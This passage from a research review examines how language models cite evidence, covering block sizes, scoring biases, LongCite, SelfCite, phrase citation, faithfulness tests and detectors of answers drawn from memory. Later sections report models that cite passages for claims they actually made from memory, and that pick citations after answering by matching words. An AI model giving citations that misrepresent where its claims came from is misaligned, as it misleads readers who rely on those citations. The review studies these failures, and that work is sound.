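The best size depended on where the evidence was in the document. The table shows Llama-70B's citation F1 for statements citing 16 to 31 sentences.

| Dataset | Blocks of 2 | Blocks of 4 | Blocks of 8 | Blocks of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining facts from several articles) | 0.315 | **0.602** | 0.565 | 0.459 |
| LongBench-Chat (varied real questions) | 0.129 | **0.485** | 0.482 | 0.443 |
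| GovReport (summaries of government reports) | 0.653 | 0.826 | 0.879 | **0.901** |
| MultiFieldQA (facts from one document) | 0.494 | 0.795 | 0.775 | **0.821** |

A sentence in a summary often condenses a long continuous passage, which can fit in one large block, but a HotpotQA answer usually depends on facts that are far apart. When Llama-70B cited only four to seven sentences on HotpotQA, single sentences scored slightly higher than four-sentence blocks (0.524 against 0.516).

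The best size depends heavily on the task, so a developer can get much of the benefit by choosing one size for each task. Wang and colleagues chose the sizes on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. Citation F1 was 16 to 30 percent higher than with single sentences, with an average gain of 23 percent. That is about 73 percent of the gain from choosing the best sizes in hindsight. However, the test didn't hold the amount of cited text fixed, so some of the gain may come from citing more text.

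### Near misses and buried evidence

Wang and colleagues explain their results by two opposing effects. First, larger blocks reduce errors in which a model finds the right part of the document but cites the wrong sentence. In their example, a statement about Alberic III depends on three consecutive sentences. When citing single sentences, the model cites the one that names him and leaves out those that establish the relationship in question. When the three sentences form one block, citing that block includes all the evidence. Among statements citing 16 to 31 sentences, GPT-OSS-120B's precision rose from 0.31 with blocks of two to 0.85 with blocks of 16.

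However, recall usually fell at the largest block sizes. The researchers suggest that irrelevant text overwhelms the model's attention, so it misses evidence it had found with smaller blocks.

This explanation has a weakness, because the model reads the same document at every block size, so larger blocks add no irrelevant text to the prompt. A simpler explanation is that 16 sentences cited as a single block all come from one part of the document, while four blocks of four can come from four parts. This would explain why Llama-70B's score fell on HotpotQA but rose on GovReport when the block size increased from four sentences to 16.

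### How much does the scoring favour large blocks?

Precision counts a block as relevant if any part of it is relevant. Suppose a model cites eight consecutive sentences, three of which are relevant and together fully support the statement. The score depends on how the developer numbered them:

| Numbering | Precision | Recall | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight single sentences | 3/8 | 1 | 0.55 |
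| One block of eight | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The cited text is identical, but the score is 83 percent higher. The example is realistic, since only 30 to 39 percent of the cited sentences were relevant when the models cited 8 to 15 single sentences. Llama-70B's F1 in that group was 79 percent higher with blocks of eight than with single sentences, so the scoring rule alone could produce a gain of that size.

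In nine of the 16 comparisons, the best block was the largest that could fit the group. At that size a statement cites exactly one block, so its precision can only be 0 or 1. These nine cases are consistent with a preference for larger blocks, but they can't show that the score peaks at a medium size.

Wang and colleagues reply that recall doesn't have this problem, since it is measured over all the cited text together, however the developer divided it. Recall peaked below the largest available size in 15 of the 16 comparisons. This is a good argument that very large blocks make citations worse, and that the scoring rule doesn't explain everything.

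But the reply doesn't show that small blocks are worse. In the paper's breakdown, recall was highest with the smallest available blocks in seven of the 16 comparisons, and in four of those seven the smallest blocks were single sentences. In these seven cases, the higher F1 of larger blocks must come from precision, the measure that favours them.

The researchers also argue that a model could maximise its precision by citing only the most relevant sentence, yet models consistently add others, which suggests to them that models naturally work with more than one sentence at a time. However, their analysis excludes every statement that cites exactly one sentence, so the remaining statements include additional sentences by definition.

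The exclusion also makes the groups hard to compare. Suppose a simple fact needs one sentence of evidence. With single sentences, a perfect citation drops out of the analysis. With blocks of eight, an equally good citation counts as eight sentences and enters the group for 8 to 15. The analysis then compares it with citations of at least eight separate sentences, which a model may have given because the statement was complicated or the model was unsure. The amount of text is the same, but the statements probably differ in difficulty. For Llama-70B, this group has 1,077 statements with blocks of eight and only 339 with single sentences.

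The judge may also be unreliable. *ForceBench*, the test introduced in *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026), pairs a claim that a cited passage supports with a version that is too strong, for example because it is more certain or covers a longer period. With ordinary instructions, four language models failed to score the supported claim higher in 47.2 percent of cases. However, Wang and colleagues' judge agreed with human annotators on the F1 of 81 percent of 200 statements. Agreement was about the same at every block size, so the judge's errors are unlikely to explain the differences between sizes. But the annotators followed the same rule for precision, so their agreement with the judge doesn't show that the rule is fair.

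A better test would add citations to the same finished answers at every block size and score the share of cited *sentences* that are relevant. In Wang and colleagues' study, changing the block size also changes the answer, so they can't tell whether small blocks disrupt the model's reasoning or only its citations.

The results may also differ for systems that add citations after answering. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025) reports that on the ALCE benchmark, citing afterwards achieved 75 percent coverage and 42 percent correctness, compared with 37 and 21 percent for citing while answering. On LongBench-Cite, the benchmark that Wang and colleagues used, coverage was 78 percent for citing afterwards and 65 percent for citing while answering, but correctness was 12 percent for both.

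Finally, Wang and colleagues didn't measure how much work it takes a reader to check the citations. While annotating, they had the impression that they often needed to read beyond blocks of one or two sentences, and that blocks of 16 or more took work because they had to find the relevant part.

### Models trained to cite sentences

*LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), an earlier comparison, favours numbered sentences over chunks of 128 tokens, or roughly three to four sentences. It tested the language model GLM-4 on LongBench-Cite, a benchmark introduced in the same paper, giving the model either the whole document or only the parts that a search had retrieved.

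| Text available for citing | When the model cited | F1 with chunks | F1 with sentences | Tokens per sentence citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document | While answering | 51.6 | 65.4 | 169 |
| Retrieved parts | While answering | 72.5 | 79.1 | 48 |
| Whole document | Afterwards | 47.3 | 57.3 | 147 |
| Retrieved parts | Afterwards | 63.8 | 62.8 | 48 |

Sentences did better in three of the four comparisons. One likely reason is that the model could cite a range, such as sentences 6 to 8, and the scoring counted it as one citation. Wang and colleagues also allowed ranges, but their definition of precision counts each sentence in a range separately. If a model cites three neighbouring sentences and only one is relevant, its precision is 1 under Zhang and colleagues' definition and 1/3 under Wang and colleagues' definition.

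With the whole document as input, the sentence citations were longer than the chunk citations, so those two rows are little help in judging shorter evidence. The rows with retrieved text are more useful, because the sentence citations there were less than half as long and scored about as well or better. But retrieved sentences worked less well than retrieved chunks as the text to answer from. GLM-4's correctness fell to 79 percent of its full-document level with sentences, compared with 87 percent with chunks.

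Zhang and colleagues then trained models to cite sentences, using examples that they produced in four steps:

1. A language model writes a question about a document and answers it.
2. A search retrieves chunks related to the answer, and the model cites the chunks that support each statement.
3. The model reads each cited chunk with its neighbours and picks out the sentences or ranges that provide the support.
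4. A filter discards answers in which fewer than 20 percent of the statements have citations.

This procedure first finds the right region and then narrows it down, so a slightly wrong result in the second step can still lead to the right sentence in the third. It produced 44,600 examples.

Training on them raised citation F1 considerably. Llama-3.1-8B scored 19.7 when simply asked to cite sentences, while the trained version, LongCite-8B, scored 72.0. GPT-4o, a much larger model without this training, scored 65.6. LongCite-8B's lead is more impressive because its citations averaged 85 tokens and GPT-4o's averaged 220, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the scoring unfairly favors longer citations. The four models that Wang and colleagues tested were general-purpose and had no such training, which may partly explain their trouble with single sentences.

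Keeping neighbouring sentences together still helped. A model trained on examples with continuous ranges of sentences had an F1 of 63.6 on the LongBench-Chat questions, compared with 50.1 for a model trained on examples with scattered sentence numbers. This supports Wang and colleagues' view that evidence often spans several sentences. Unlike a fixed block, though, a range can start and end wherever the evidence does.

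### Learning from removed sentences

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, improved LongCite-8B without any further labels. For each statement, the model proposes ten sets of sentences to cite. The method then scores each set by how the model's own probability for the statement changes:

Reward = log P(statement, cited sentences alone) − log P(statement, context without the cited sentences)

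The reward combines sufficiency and comprehensiveness in one number. In the earlier Hastings example, the answer had a probability of 0.85 with the evidence alone and 0.30 with the evidence removed, so the reward would be log(0.85 ÷ 0.30) = 1.04.

Choosing the set with the highest reward raised the citation F1 from 73.8 to 77.5. The starting score is higher than 72.0 because Chuang and colleagues reran LongCite-8B. Training the model to prefer such sets raised the F1 to 77.9, and doing both raised it to 79.1. Answer correctness barely changed after the training, from 69.6 to 69.8.

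Choosing citation sets by reward raised recall on HotpotQA from 60.8 to 67.2 and precision from 77.9 to 81.0. Always choosing the longest set raised recall to 66.5 but lowered precision to 73.6, so citing more text doesn't alone explain the improvement. The preferred sets tended to be slightly longer, and the model could learn to imitate their length, so the training needed a correction. Without it, F1 on HotpotQA fell from 64.1 before training to 60.5.

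Chuang and colleagues also used ContextCite to select sentences for Llama-3.1-8B. With 256 ablations, its selections scored 68.9, although the same model had scored only 19.7 when asked to write the citations itself. Sentences were evidently a workable unit, and the difficulty was in getting the model to name the right ones. (These scores measure support, not influence.)

### Can a model cite phrases?

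Phrases are harder to cite correctly than whole documents. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) asked models to follow each claim with the name of a document and an exact quotation from it. On three datasets, the small model Qwen3-8B had an F1 of 33.9 to 58.1 for citing the right documents, but only 5.6 to 12.8 for quoting the right passages.

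Some errors were small copying mistakes, so the researchers replaced each inexact quotation with the most similar text in the cited document if the two shared enough words. On one dataset, this version of the system raised Qwen3-8B's quotation score from 12.8 to 61.9. The repair can't explain the whole gain, because the score for choosing documents also rose, from 33.9 to 81.0. The system also made the model try again after an invalid citation, which may account for much of the rest. Quotation scores improved in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, but Gemma's fell from 28.8 to 20.9 on biomedical questions.

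A correctly copied phrase may still leave out something the reader needs. *LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) lets a reader highlight part of a finished answer and ask for its source. The method first rewrites the highlighted words so that they make sense on their own, for example by replacing "they" with "consumers". A language model then selects the source phrases that support the rewritten text.

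Citing phrases instead of whole sentences could shorten the cited text by more than half. In a set of news summaries for which people marked the evidence, the phrases supporting one fact averaged 128 characters, while the sentences containing them averaged 279.

Models gave shorter citations, but these supported a smaller share of the facts. Hirsch and colleagues started with a system that already cited short passages in long answers to questions. Their method reduced the cited text from 43 words to 17, not counting common words such as "the". An automatic check found that the cited text supported 83.0 percent of the facts, down from 88.0 percent. When each fact had to make sense alone, the drop was larger, from 83.9 to 69.6 percent.

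The automatic check may also underestimate how much support is lost when the method narrows citations from whole documents to phrases. The automatic score for stand-alone facts fell from 71.0 to 65.4 percent, while the score from the researchers' own judgements, based on only 20 examples with each kind of citation, fell from 90.9 to 59.5 percent. The phrases often left out a name or the general topic. In one case, they covered the issues in a confirmation hearing but omitted that it was for the Supreme Court.

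Training may reduce this problem. *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the date the Great Barrier Reef became a UNESCO site as an example. The sentence with the answer begins "Designated a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 1981", then describes threats to "the reef" without naming it. The annotators marked only the relevant part of that sentence and the nearest earlier clause that names the reef.

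A Llama model trained on such examples had a word-overlap F1 of 0.655 against the annotators' selections, compared with 0.533 for LongCite-8B. LongCite-8B was at a disadvantage because it can cite only whole sentences, and the annotators had marked parts of sentences. Training also raised Qwen2.5-7B's F1 from 0.462 to 0.732. This gain is better evidence that models can learn to cite phrases together with the context they need, although the researchers had only 800 human-labelled examples for training and testing.

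## Does the selected text show what the model used

A model can recover its answer from a short selection even if it didn't rely on those words when it had the full text. If two sentences in the Hastings context identify William as the duke, the model could recover his name from either one, including the one it hadn't used. A model that learned about the battle in training might need only the word "Hastings". Grow-and-Clip's informativeness score would be perfect in each case, and it would also be perfect if the model reproduced a wrong answer from the selection.

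### Questions reduced to one word

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, showed how little text a model may need to give the same answer. They repeatedly removed the word that seemed to matter least to the model's confidence, for as long as the answer stayed exactly the same. On SQuAD, they shortened the question and left the context intact.

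In one passage, John Jacob Astor IV invests $100,000 in a new lighting system, but Tesla spends the money on his Colorado Springs experiments. When the question is "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model answers correctly with a confidence of 0.78. When every word of the question except "did" is removed, no person could tell what the question was, but the model gives the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. The formula for sufficiency would give this one-word question an excellent score of 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13.

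The shortest questions that preserved the model's answer averaged 2.27 words. For 200 questions that the model had answered correctly, people's F1 fell from 80.6 with the original wording to 31.7 with the shortened versions. People also had little preference between these versions and questions of the same length made by deleting words at random, choosing the former 53.7 percent of the time.

One possible explanation is that the model never relied on most of the question. Another passage states where the Panthers and the Broncos each practised before the Super Bowl. When the question is about the Broncos, the procedure removes "Broncos" first, and the model stays confident in the right answer. If the model didn't need the team's name, the deletion has exposed a real flaw, which Feng and colleagues attribute to the model rather than to the method.

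But deleting a word can also change how the model treats the remaining words. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after one other word was removed. The words left at the end may therefore reveal little about how the model handled the original question.

The researchers reduced the problem by training the model to be unsure about shortened questions. The training maximises:

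log P(correct answer, full question) + λ × entropy of the answers to the shortened question

Entropy is highest when the model assigns equal probability to all answers, and λ sets the weight given to entropy. After the training, the shortest questions averaged 4.97 words, and people's F1 on them rose to 51.6. The Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. The model's accuracy on full questions didn't drop.

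Newer language models can also do without much of their input. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) reports that more than 99.5 percent of a set of ordinary prompts could lose tokens, 23.8 on average, without changing the model's continuation. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) tested prompts that include worked examples and found that, on average, 65.3 percent of the characters weren't needed to keep the content of the output the same. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figure reached 87.3 percent. Worked examples tend to repeat each other, which probably explains much of this result. Even so, a model may have used a piece of text that it didn't need to produce the same output.

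### Text unlike the training data

A question that consists only of "did" differs from ordinary training data, as does the Hastings keyword string. Many researchers have objected that a drop in confidence on such an input is hard to interpret.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the objection needs a better argument, because removing the words did cause the drop for that particular trained model. They argue that a model's response to unfamiliar text depends partly on chance, such as its random weights before training. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, so an explanation shaped by chance misleads them.

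Their example is a model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. A researcher measures a word's importance by replacing it with a mask token, a placeholder that never appeared in this training, and checking how far the probability falls. Two copies of the model that differ only in their starting weights might both give "delightful" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If one copy gives the mask token 0.50 and the other gives it 0.90, the word's importance is 0.45 in the first copy and 0.05 in the second, even though both learned the same thing about "delightful".

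Hase and colleagues propose training models on shortened text, so that such inputs are no longer unlike the training data. For every training example, they add a copy with the same correct label that keeps 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy on full texts by an average of 0.7 points across six classification datasets, and raised accuracy on shortened texts by up to 22.9 points.

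The retraining also showed how much unfamiliar inputs had improved the usual scores. The researchers tried many random selections for each example and kept the best one. On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the sufficiency of these selections (lower is better) was −1.5 points with ordinary models and 15.4 with the retrained ones. With an ordinary model, random search therefore found words that made the model slightly more confident than the full text did. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, comprehensiveness fell from 55.8 to 31.6 after retraining.

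*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) similarly hides words during training and reports no loss of performance on 16 datasets. *F-Fidelity* (2024) also trains the model further before testing explanations. These remedies require access to the model's weights, which users of commercial systems don't have. A retrained model may also behave differently from the one that gave the answer.

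Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, leave the model unchanged and compare each selection with 50 random selections of the same size. They also remove the other words in two ways, by deleting them and by replacing them with words from other examples. To measure how much of the prediction survives, they use:

Share preserved = (score with selection − score with no text) ÷ (score with full text − score with no text)

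In their illustration, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78 and an empty review 0.50. The selected words are "gorgeous" and "seductive".

| What happens to the other words | Score | Share preserved | Random selections beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.72 | 0.79 | 92% |
| Replaced | 0.61 | 0.39 | 68% |

Deleting the selected text and replacing it can lead to opposite conclusions. When Llama-3.2 judged whether one sentence followed from another, the words with the most attention beat 86.4 percent of random selections when text was deleted, but only 42.6 percent when it was replaced. Across 56 combinations of model, dataset and selection method, 18 did worse than random when text was deleted, though nine of these were within five percentage points of 50 percent.

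Basu and Chakraborty also found no detectable correlation between these results and how closely the selected words matched the words people had marked. Agreement with human labels is therefore a poor substitute for testing what a model relies on.

### Changing a fact in the passages

Abbas and colleagues avoid deleting anything. They change a fact and ask the question again:

1. A model answers a question from five retrieved passages and adds citations.
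2. A program finds a number that appears in both the answer and the passages, and replaces it throughout the passages with a false one.
3. The model answers the same question from the edited passages.
4. If it now gives the false number, the claim counts as coming from the passages. If it repeats the original number, the claim counts as coming from memory.

The edited passages are still ordinary prose, so the objection about unfamiliar text is much weaker. In one test, the researchers changed the date of the first iPhone to 1967, and Qwen2.5-7B wrote that Apple released it on June 29, 1967. In another, they changed a date to 1952 in passages about *Smokey and the Bandit*, but the model still dated the film to 1977 and cited three passages.

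| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

The four larger models added citations to 89 to 100 percent of the claims they made from memory, about as often as they did for claims from the passages. A reader therefore can't tell from a citation whether a claim came from the passages or from memory.

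The percentages depend on how far the new number is from the original. The figures in the table come from moving dates by 18 to 40 years. For Qwen2.5-7B, the measured rate of reliance on memory was 4.6 percent when dates moved by two to five years and 16.3 percent when they moved by 120 to 200. So some of what the test counts as reliance on memory is the model reasonably rejecting an implausible date.

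In about a quarter of its records, the largest Qwen model gave the false number but wrote that it seemed wrong. After one edit, for example, it wrote that the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired in 2029, then added that the dates seemed unusually high. The researchers count these answers as coming from the passages. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3 to 20.0 percent.

An earlier version of the test edited the passages but mistakenly left their titles unchanged, so a model could still read the original year in a title. Qwen2.5-7B's rate in that version was 18.7 percent, more than twice the corrected figure.

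### Can a support check detect memory?

Rerunning every question with edited passages is slow, so Abbas and colleagues looked for a quicker way to identify claims from memory. They compared methods by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen claim from memory gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen claim from the passages. Suppose two memory claims score 0.9 and 0.4, and three passage claims score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The memory claim scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

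The most common check on a citation is whether the passage supports the claim. The researchers did this check with a language model trained to judge whether one text implies another. Its AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.55 for all six models, no better than chance. For Qwen2.5-7B, checking only the cited passage gave an AUROC of 0.53.

Abbas and colleagues argue that this happens because a model that answers from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. Their argument is a good one for ordinary documents, as the earlier Berlin example showed.

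But the argument doesn't explain this result, because the edits had removed the original number from every passage. In Qwen2.5-7B's 35 claims from memory, the cited passage never contained the number in the claim, so a competent support check should have caught most of them. Instead, the checker gave these claims a higher average support score than the claims from the passages (0.329 against 0.214). Three other checkers were no more useful. The experiment shows that these checkers are bad at detecting changed numbers. A perfect checker would do better here, but it still couldn't identify claims from memory when the passages agree with them.

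### Measuring one word of the answer

The comparison described earlier, of the model's predictions with and without the passages, gave a better signal. These are the averages across the six models:

| What the method measures | Part of the answer | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Change when all the passages are present or absent | The disputed token | 0.79 |
| Change when all the passages are present or absent | The whole sentence | 0.67–0.70 |
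| Effect of single passages, mostly by removing them | The whole claim | 0.59–0.67 |
| Whether the passages support the claim | The whole claim | 0.51 |

A sentence has about a dozen tokens, and only one contains the disputed number. Suppose the passages change the log-probability of that token by 2.4 and leave the other 11 unchanged. The average change per token is only 0.2, which normal variation between sentences could easily hide. Measuring the single token avoids this averaging, although the improvement was statistically significant for only three of the six models.

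The first row uses a finer answer unit, so the result doesn't show that evidence should consist of single words. The third row uses a finer evidence unit, the single passage, but its scores are no better than those in the second. No method in the table measured the effect of single words in the passages. The comparison supports checking one fact in an answer at a time, such as a date, but a system could still show the reader a whole sentence or paragraph as evidence for that date.

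### What the model knew and what it used

The result has several practical limits. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. The method needs the model's token probabilities, as ContextCite does, and it applies only to numbers. About 70 percent of the answers in the main dataset contained a suitable number, compared with 16.5 and 21.8 percent in two other datasets.

The researchers also knew which number they had changed, but a detector in use would have to find the suspicious one. When they scored every number in Qwen2.5-7B's answers and took the most suspicious, the AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.668. The detector ranked the disputed number first in 51.3 percent of answers, compared with 26.3 percent for picking at random.

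A more fundamental problem is that the signal reflects what a model had already learned more than what it used. Abbas and colleagues split Qwen2.5-7B's claims by whether the model could produce the number without any passages.

| Could the model give the number without passages? | Claims | From memory | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 220 | 29 (13.2%) | 0.651 |
| No | 205 | 6 (2.9%) | 0.812 |

The model had memorized the number in 220 cases, but in 191 of them it still followed the edited passages. Having a fact in memory made an answer from memory more likely, but far from certain. The detector performed worst on these 220 cases, where it is most important to distinguish what the model has memorized from what it used to answer.

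The editing test has a related weakness. It shows which source the model follows when its memory and the passages disagree, but in ordinary use they usually agree, so either could supply the answer. A model that answers 1967 after the passages are edited to give that year may still have been able to produce 2007 from memory. The test therefore can't establish how much each source contributed to the original answer.

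The detector isn't accurate enough to act on. No matter how few claims it flagged, at most 45 percent of them came from memory, so most of the flags would have been false alarms.

### Citations chosen after the answer

A model that answers from memory still has to choose a passage to cite. Wallat and colleagues suspect that it sometimes just looks for one with matching words, which they call post-rationalization. They tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to give answers with citations. They took a short phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another passage and asked the question again. The added phrase provides no facts, so it should give the model no reason to cite that passage.

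Command R+ cited the altered passage 12 percent of the time when the passage came from a random document. It did so 57 percent of the time when it had identified the passage as relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55 percent of the time when it had cited the passage for something else. These rates show how easily added words can cause a citation, but not how often models cite this way in normal use.

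Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the passage about Ledger was still available.

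Short evidence could make such a citation look better than it is. If a system showed only the matching words, the reader would see "Heath Ledger plays the" and probably be satisfied. With the full passage, the reader could at least see that the source was about a cartoon.

When the words were added to relevant passages that the model hadn't cited, the model switched its citation to those passages in 14.0, 9.1, 14.8 and 2.9 percent of cases on four datasets. These rates are far below 57 percent, but the models and prompts differed. Wallat and colleagues also appear to have counted only answers that repeated the chosen phrase, roughly two thirds of the total, while Khan and Bhuyan counted all answers.

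The new study also shows why the test needs a comparison without the added words. Of the passages that the model had already cited for something else, 79 to 90 percent still had a citation somewhere in the new answer. All of them had a citation before the change, so the high rate is not evidence that the added words caused the citations. When the researchers counted only citations for the sentence they had copied from, the rate was 11 to 20 percent.

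Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another interpretation of their results, that the model may have cited the altered passage in a clumsy attempt to follow instructions. The prompt told it to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage did contain words from the answer. Khan and Bhuyan haven't checked by hand how often this explanation fits.

The researchers tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model, using rewards based mainly on whether the final answer was correct. None chose citations detectably better than the original model, and one did slightly worse on one dataset. The study could have missed an improvement of a few points, but probably not one of seven or more.

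### Inside a model that cites

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that control whether it adds a citation. They asked it the same question twice, once with a relevant document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an irrelevant one. Immediately after the answer, they measured how strongly the model preferred an opening bracket, which begins a citation, to a full stop. They then copied the internal values of one component from one run into the other and calculated:

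Effect = (preference after copying − preference with irrelevant document) ÷ (preference with relevant document − preference with irrelevant document)

Suppose the preference is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If copying one component into the second run raises its preference to 1, the effect is (1 + 2) ÷ (4 + 2) = 0.5, so that component accounts for half of the difference between the runs.

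The process seems to begin with matching names. An early layer changes how the model represents "Uganda" in the document, and this affects its representation of "Uganda" in the question, which may mark that the document mentions the same country. Many components in the middle layers then contribute, and later ones make a citation more or less likely. The model's representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences.

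van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing may run in parallel with answering. Their interventions provide some support for this. By amplifying the components that encourage citations, they restored more than 90 percent of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers. Weakening the necessary components removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations, with a small loss of accuracy. If one can switch citations on without changing the answers, a citation is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer.

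However, the researchers studied one model, mostly with a single document at a time, and didn't trace how it produced the answers. The two processes could share components they didn't examine. The irrelevant documents were also about other subjects, so matching names was enough to identify the relevant one. A document about Uganda's coffee exports would be a harder test, because it names the country in the question but not its capital.
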